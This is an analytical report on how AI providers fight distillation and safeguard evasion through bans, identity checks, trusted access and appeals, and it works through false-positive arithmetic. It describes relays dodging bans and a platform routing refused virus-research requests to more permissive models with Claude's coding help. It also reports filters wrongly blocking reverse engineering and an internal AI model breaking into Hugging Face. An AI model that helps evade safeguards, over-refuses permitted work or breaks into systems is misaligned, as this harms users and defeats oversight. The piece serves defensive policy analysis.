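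On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published an advisory that named six Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies described requests spread across accounts, cloud services and resellers, much as Anthropic had. The ministry rejected the advisory the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral and common practice. Anthropic's longer report came out on 10 September, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), so the ministry was not responding to it.

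The advisory adds some support to Anthropic's account, but perhaps less than it seems, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and some of the agencies' evidence may be Anthropic's own. In February, Anthropic said it had identified Moonshot partly by matching request data to the public profiles of senior staff, and had checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against its product plans. That sounds like reasonable evidence, but outsiders can't examine it, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. The existence of large networks of fake accounts seems much better established than each company's exact total or how much the harvested answers improved anyone's model.

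Other critics object to the complaint itself. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that sceptical commentators online pointed to accusations about Anthropic's own data collection, including a case over scraping Reddit. Lichtenberg also notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) argues that the phrase "distillation attack" lumps together breach of contract, fake accounts and the silent forwarding of users' requests. The commentary is right to separate these, because someone could think that training on Claude's answers is acceptable and still conclude that bans failed to stop the fake accounts.

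### Why the number of bans can mislead

Suppose a relay opens 500 accounts a day and the provider bans each one after 40 days. The relay then has 500 × 40 = 20,000 working accounts at any time, and the provider bans 500 a day. If the provider learns to find accounts after 20 days, the relay shrinks to 10,000 accounts, but bans eventually return to 500 a day because that is how many accounts the relay opens. If the relay then opens 1,000 a day, it gets back to 20,000 accounts and daily bans double.

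So a provider can halve the size of a relay without banning more accounts per day, or ban twice as many while the relay stays the same size. It would learn more from tracking how long accounts survive and how much traffic the relay carries than from counting bans.

For the relay's owner, an account is worth opening if it earns more than it costs. If it costs *c* to set up and earns *v* a day for *L* days, it makes a profit when

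*v* × *L* > *c*.

Faster bans reduce *L*, and identity checks raise *c*. In a hypothetical case, an account costs $20 and earns $2 a day, so it breaks even after ten days. Banning it sooner would make it unprofitable. If the account would otherwise last 40 days, the provider could instead require documents that cost more than $60 to fake. A company collecting training data for its next flagship model may value a day's answers far more than a reseller or petty fraudster would, so a check that makes accounts unprofitable for them may barely slow the company.

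A provider can also limit what a disguised customer gets without knowing who the customer is. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model. The US agencies go further and recommend subtly altering responses when a company detects malicious distillation, according to the news site MeriTalk. This is riskier for honest customers, because anyone the provider flags by mistake would get worse answers with no error message to report.

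### A blocked virus project that carried on

The filter and the ban both worked in Anthropic's first biology case, the blocked grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever. The project also covered changes that could help the virus evade immunity. Anthropic had evidence that the filter had blocked every exchange associated with the application. It investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

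The investigation led to the covert platform for life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other affected AI companies.

The operator still returned within days, and the scientists kept their access. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

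Before the ban, the platform sent a competitor's model only the requests that Claude would refuse. Afterwards, the developers routed biology questions to more permissive models from the start. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developers described as a fix for excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its output.

The filter achieved more than the ban. It blocked the application regardless of who made the request, while the ban only delayed the operator by a few days and required some new identities. But the filter didn't flag the later editing work, and it had no control over the other models' output. Anthropic failed to prevent access to Claude, but it does not assert that the scientists intended harm, so that access did not necessarily contribute to a weapon.

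### Where banned customers go

How much a ban reduces the help customers get depends on how useful the alternatives are. Suppose 80% of banned customers switch to another model that is 90% as useful for their purpose, and the rest stop using AI models for this purpose. As a group, banned customers keep 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the help they had, so the ban removes only 28%. If the other model were 30% as useful, the ban would remove 76%.

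The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's second biology case used two of the company's weakest models, which could do little beyond clerical work. The scientists on the covert platform moved to a competitor's model, and Anthropic doesn't say how capable that model was.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu, which operates as Z.ai outside China, wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of leading American models before releasing its own GLM 5.3. It tried Claude Fable first but eventually gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered too much. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers.

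Fable's safeguards therefore protected Fable, but Zhipu lost little by switching if the other company's best model was nearly as good at these tasks. A provider can't fix this by improving its own filter. It can warn the other company, as Anthropic says it does where appropriate, but the other company decides whether to act.

A banned customer can also switch to an open-weight model, which the developer can't cut off by closing an account. Many people would have to rent hardware to run a large one, and the hosting company could screen them, but customers with their own hardware would avoid that check.

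Distillation could make this problem worse. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it. Its research found that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If the copier then releases the weights, customers banned by every provider can use them. The added danger depends on how much distillation contributed to the released models, which is disputed, and on how good they would have become without it. Honest businesses also depend on these models. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, according to the ministry's July statement.

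### Checking identity on suspicion

Anthropic verifies the identity of only some customers. It can ask for proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or an account operating from an unsupported country like China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail to provide that proof.

Checking identity only when an account looks suspicious spares most customers the trouble, but it misses disguised customers whose accounts look normal. If a provider found 30% of a relay's 20,000 accounts suspicious, it could remove at most 6,000 this way. The other 14,000 would keep operating without an identity check. Checking everyone at sign-up would cover all of them, but the provider would have to collect documents from many honest people.

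Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts it has asked to verify or how many failed, so outsiders can't tell how well the checks work. The closest measured effect is from advertising, where verification initially cut scam ads by up to 29% in Meta's tests. The effect may differ for AI providers, because a scam advertiser has to reach the public from its own account, whereas a relay can serve any number of hidden users through one person with genuine identity documents. Checking the account holder is therefore more useful if the provider also controls resale, as OpenAI tries to do by requiring approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

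### What trusted access changes

Under a trusted access programme, the provider keeps a capability closed until a customer shows a reason to be let in, instead of looking for reasons to exclude them. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to anyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. When it announced the model in November 2026, it said organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model. OpenAI limits some models and features in its API to organisations that have verified themselves with business documents and government ID.

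For biology, Anthropic wants evidence about the account and its institution, and enough stored data to detect misuse. It expects to combine trusted access with filters for the highest-risk content, so approval alone would not give access to everything, and some monitoring would continue after approval. An approved customer who misuses the access can still lose it, and may find it harder to return. OpenAI, for example, lets each person verify only one account or organisation.

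Identity checks can justify answering questions that a provider would otherwise have to refuse, because they raise the share of honest users among those with access. Suppose that 100,000 people want access to a capability and 100 of them would misuse it. Opening it to everyone does more good than harm only if one misuse does less than 999 times as much harm as one honest use does good. If a check rejects 90 of the 100 malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, it admits 10 malicious and 94,905 honest applicants, and the limit rises to about 9,500 times. The check also denies access to 4,995 honest applicants.

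The 90% estimate matters most and is the hardest to establish. A check on institutions should easily stop a teenager who claims to run a laboratory, but it may not stop a scientist with a real post, laboratory and publication record whose employer has a secret purpose. Staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, would have had excellent professional references.

Some evidence suggests that restricting access works against distillation. Since February, Anthropic has detected distillation campaigns by seven Chinese companies, all targeting models that anyone could buy. It has seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are closed to the general public. But Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed, and the companies may have been satisfied with the public models.

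According to the February disclosure, fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which are all meant for people with a particular status. Those accounts did not necessarily give access to dangerous capabilities. Still, a special status attracts people who want to fake it, and access to a model with fewer safeguards is more attractive than a student account.

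### Privacy and exclusion

An identity check creates a record that links a person's legal name to what they ask an AI model. Someone who asks about an illness, an abusive partner or their government's crimes may have good reason not to want such a record, even if they trust the provider. Thieves may also steal the documents people submit. The Russian espionage group that used Claude to rebuild its malware stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government authority. Such records could help criminals pass identity checks elsewhere, although a live selfie makes that harder.

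Checks on institutions favour people who belong to one. An independent security researcher may do the same work as a bank's security team but have no employer to vouch for them. Rules about countries are even less precise. Chikungunya has no licensed treatment, but a scientist who wants to develop one in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve can't get access, even with proof that the work is peaceful.

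Some people whom providers exclude will use relays, where they may have less privacy than before because relay operators often save conversations without asking. Anthropic found names, contact details and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users in the requests that Xiaomi sent to Claude through relays. Those users had used Xiaomi's own models, often through services popular in the United States and Europe, and had done nothing to get around a restriction.

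### Banning an account or an organisation

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of suspicious accounts before it acts, instead of banning the accounts one at a time. In the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic closed only the first pool of accounts, which let Alibaba know that it had been found and left the second pool available. If Anthropic had known about both pools and closed them together, Alibaba would have had to build a new one.

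But mapping a whole network of accounts takes time, and the customer keeps getting answers while the provider watches. At the peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, another week would have given Alibaba about 20 million more. Waiting makes sense if the provider expects to find most of the remaining accounts and each answer does limited damage, as with distillation. If the customer is carrying out a break-in or working on a dangerous virus, the provider should usually stop the account it has found and accept that the others may become harder to find.

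Mistakes also affect more people when a relay serves many customers through one account, which may carry Alibaba's requests on Monday and a student's on Tuesday. A provider that attributes all of the account's requests to Alibaba will overstate the size of the campaign, and one that bans everybody connected with an organisation may cut off employees who had no part in the campaign. Shell companies can let a banned owner keep access, because the provider has to trace who owns a business before it can apply the ban.

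An AI company can refuse to serve an organisation, but it can't penalise one that comes back under another name, as a government can. Fortune (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, aimed at foreign entities that use American technology through cloud services in ways that could seriously endanger national security. The bill would cover negligent as well as deliberate access. It was still in committee in June.

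## How many honest customers are blocked by mistake?

A gatekeeper can be right about 99% of honest customers and still block more honest customers than violators, because honest customers far outnumber violators. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 1 in 1,000 belongs to a disguised violator. The provider screens them with a gatekeeper as accurate as the AI agent that audited fine-tuning jobs, which detected 56.2% of adversarial jobs at a false positive rate of 1%. It would block 9,990 honest customers and 562 violators.

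The gatekeeper flags 562 of the 1,000 violators and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest customers. About 5% of the flagged customers are violators, so a provider that banned everyone flagged would ban about 18 honest customers for each violator.

### What a second check adds

The provider can check the flagged accounts a second time before it acts. In this table, the second check also detects 56.2% of the violators it examines.

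| Accounts | Violators | Honest customers | Share who are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by one check | 562 | 9,990 | 5% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 316 | 100 | 76% |
| Flagged by two checks with a shared blind spot | 316 | 4,995 | 6% |

If the two checks are independent, the second wrongly flags only 1% of the 9,990 honest customers that the first flagged, and precision rises to 76%. But 246 more violators escape, and the detection rate falls to about 32%.

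The two checks are independent if an honest customer flagged by the first is no more likely than any other honest customer to fail the second. This is often untrue. For example, the first check might flag many people for studying the code inside devices they own. A second check that reads the same requests can't tell who owns the devices either, so it will tend to make the same mistake. If it wrongly confirms half of the honest customers flagged by the first check, as in the last row, precision barely improves and the provider still loses the 246 violators.

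Two checks can also miss the same violators. A provider could act when either check flags an account, which would raise the detection rate to about 81% if the checks were independent. But if the 438 violators missed by the first check were all as well disguised as Larkfield, a second check of the same text would catch only about four of them.

Because Anthropic's classifiers are all versions of Claude, they may share some blind spots. A check that uses different evidence, such as confirmation from the target of a security test, is safer.

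### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The percentages below are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
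| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become better at correcting them, but these totals don't show which.

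The success rates of about 3% and 11% are not false positive rates. Anthropic does not publish how many honest customers it has or how many of them it bans by mistake.

About 96.5% of the bans in early 2026 led to no appeal. If those bans were mistaken as often as appealed bans were overturned, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in total. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal. But 42,000, the number of successful appeals, is probably too low, because some wrongly banned users will open another account or switch to a competitor instead, and some appeals will fail even though the customer did nothing wrong. With an invented total of 100 million honest accounts, the false positive rate for the half-year would be 0.04% if 42,000 bans were mistaken and 1.2% if 1.2 million were.

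The totals also mix different kinds of violation. Anthropic's reports on 2024 and early 2025 mentioned only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban, but since its report on late 2025 it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. A scientist in an unsupported country may lose an account while doing peaceful research. Anthropic would count that ban as correct, so the number of harmless people it bans may be much larger than the number of its mistakes. A reseller that relays customers' requests can lose thousands of accounts without appealing, which makes reversals look rare as a share of bans.

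Anthropic could get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If reviewers found 50 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the true error rate would probably be between 4% and 6%, or roughly 400,000 to 700,000 of the 11.4 million. The reviewers would need some evidence beyond the original record, or they might repeat the original mistakes.

### What other companies publish

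OpenAI publishes no comparable count. Its *Trust & transparency* counts child safety reports and government requests for user data, but not bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI reports complaints from the European Union separately. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that those reports count some warnings as suspensions, which makes them hard to compare with Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section on accuracy and possible errors, which describes how the company trains and supervises its reviewers but gives no error rate for bans.

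The closest comparison comes from app stores. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple terminated 193,035 developer accounts in 2025, nearly all for fraud. It received 10,127 appeals and restored 499 accounts, or 4.9% of appeals. Apple explains that most appeals fail because most of the accounts were terminated for fraud. This reasoning is a little circular, because an appeal is supposed to determine whether there was fraud. IBTimes UK's *Apple's App Store released its annual report* notes that Apple has not published a false positive rate.

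Social networks and online shops reverse far more of their decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decisions about their posts or accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them.

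Reversal rates differ so much between companies that they can't be measuring the same thing. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates that in late 2025 YouTube reversed 9.6% of the complaints it decided and the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%. A shop might take down a product until the seller supplies a missing document, then restore it, and that reversal would count the same as an admission of error, so SHEIN isn't necessarily ten times as careless as YouTube.

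### People who took apart their own devices

In autumn 2026, some OpenAI and Anthropic customers ran into trouble over reverse engineering (figuring out how a device or program works by taking it apart). A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made this much easier by connecting AI programming agents to the software inside household devices. *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) describes people who used such agents to revive gadgets their manufacturers had abandoned or to remove surveillance ads from their televisions.

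*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) dates the first reports of bans from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to 12 October. On 23 October, a security researcher who goes by log4j reported losing an OpenAI account holding about $500 for "cyber abuse". The researcher had been studying a Samsung television and denied ever using OpenAI's service to find or exploit vulnerabilities.

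Three days later, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote on X that "these blocks are mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

OpenAI restored log4j's account 11 days after the ban. 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that OpenAI's email apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, without mentioning reverse engineering. The email is better evidence of a mistake than a user's complaint, because OpenAI could examine the account's history. But it establishes only one mistake, and OpenAI has not said how many people it banned in this way. "Mostly accidental" also allows for some bans that OpenAI would defend.

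Anthropic's users complained mainly about blocked requests. Flagged cybersecurity requests and some biology questions go to an older model, and KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) explains that the rest of the session then stays on that model. Anthropic's documentation calls this "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag". Users reported false alarms while working on a driver for their own 3D printer and on an old video game. Some also said that Claude refused to decompile programs (turn them back into readable code).

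Koebler thinks big AI companies use the restrictions to protect other big companies from their customers. Matt Brown, a professional security tester, offers the simpler explanation that AI companies' filters err on the strict side because the companies are under pressure not to help criminals. Brown's account fits the evidence better. Anthropic's policy permits research on systems that the customer owns, but its classifier reacts to the task because it has no information about who owns the device.

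Strict filters can also obstruct defenders in an emergency. According to 新智元, an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Claude. Claude's safeguards often blocked analysis of the attack logs, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Brown is also buying hardware to run models. Some of the customers a provider most wants to keep can therefore leave its supervision altogether, while device owners with less skill or money may give up.

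A second wave of complaints began around 7 November, when many ChatGPT users reported that OpenAI had closed their accounts without warning. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) found that most reports involved resold, shared or student accounts, or accounts registered in countries with lower prices, but some came from people who said they had used ChatGPT only for themselves. OpenAI had not announced how many accounts it had closed or why. It may well have been running a justified campaign against resellers that also closed some honest customers' accounts, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many.

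### How sure should a provider be before it acts?

The rule for refusing requests also works for acting against a flagged customer. If *p* is the probability that the customer is a violator, *H* the harm that acting would prevent and *C* the harm it would do to an honest person, the provider should act when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If blocking an honest customer does as much harm as serving a violator, the provider should act once guilt is more likely than not. If the violator could do 1,000 times as much harm, a 0.1% chance of guilt is enough. By the same reasoning, Meta's rule of banning advertisers only at 95% certainty would make sense if one wrongful ban did as much harm as leaving 19 fraudsters in business.

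In the example with a million accounts, banning after a single check is better than doing nothing if stopping one violator prevents more harm than 18 wrongful bans would cause. But running the second, independent check would spare 9,890 honest customers, though it would also let 246 violators go. Skipping it makes sense only if stopping one violator prevents more harm than about 40 wrongful bans would cause. Helping someone spread a dangerous virus could easily do that much harm, but helping someone send some spam would not.

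Strictness is easiest to justify when misuse would cause irreversible harm, because the provider can at least restore an account it closed by mistake. A long investigation also gives a real attacker more time.

However, *H* includes only the harm that the action would prevent. Banning one of a relay's 20,000 accounts prevents very little harm, whereas an honest customer usually has one account and may lose years of notes with it. The same ban can therefore hurt an innocent person more than a guilty organisation.

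The provider can lower *C* by choosing a milder response. Passing a suspicious request to an older model may give an honest customer a lower-quality answer, so weak evidence can be enough to justify it. A permanent ban needs much stronger evidence. Verification can also help. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is open to independent researchers, and OpenAI has a similar scheme for defensive work, but neither guarantees approval.

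### What a fair appeal needs

Due process means that people learn what they are accused of, can respond, and can have someone else review the decision. It matters most when the provider can't see the decisive fact, because the customer may be able to prove it. For instance, a photograph and a receipt could show that a customer owns the television they are studying.

OpenAI said in its report for 2024 that people review appeals against account closures. But OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that OpenAI "may notify" users of its reasons. 凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes a subscriber who lost an account in November because of a supposed link to another closed account. The subscriber denied having any other account and appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal about an hour later. An hour may be long enough to check a link between two accounts, but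 the subscriber could hardly dispute the link without seeing the evidence.

An independent reviewer could examine evidence that the provider keeps secret to avoid helping customers who disguise their intent. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under the Digital Services Act, already does this for several social networks, but not for AI providers. Its decisions aren't binding.

An outside reviewer still needs the company's cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts by March 2026, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those the centre had decided. Where they did, the centre overturned 35% of the suspensions. When a platform supplies nothing, the centre can rule for the user by default, as it did in 72% of all its decisions. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that such bodies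 ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided in late 2025. Default rulings probably explain much of that figure, and many of the rulings reflect missing evidence rather than a platform's mistake.

Appeals also attract abuse. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions in the same half-year for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded. Google requires some suspended advertisers to verify their identity before they can appeal, and bars them from appealing after three failed attempts. That discourages people with false papers but also shuts out honest advertisers whose documents the system can't read.

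Appeals can also take too long. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which could ruin a small business that depends on one provider. Google's *We've significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* reports that Google resolves 99% of advertisers' appeals within 24 hours, which suggests that a large company can answer quickly, though quick answers can still be wrong. When the possible harm is serious, a provider can suspend the account first and hear the customer within a day or two. Meanwhile, it could let the customer download their files, unless the files are dangerous.
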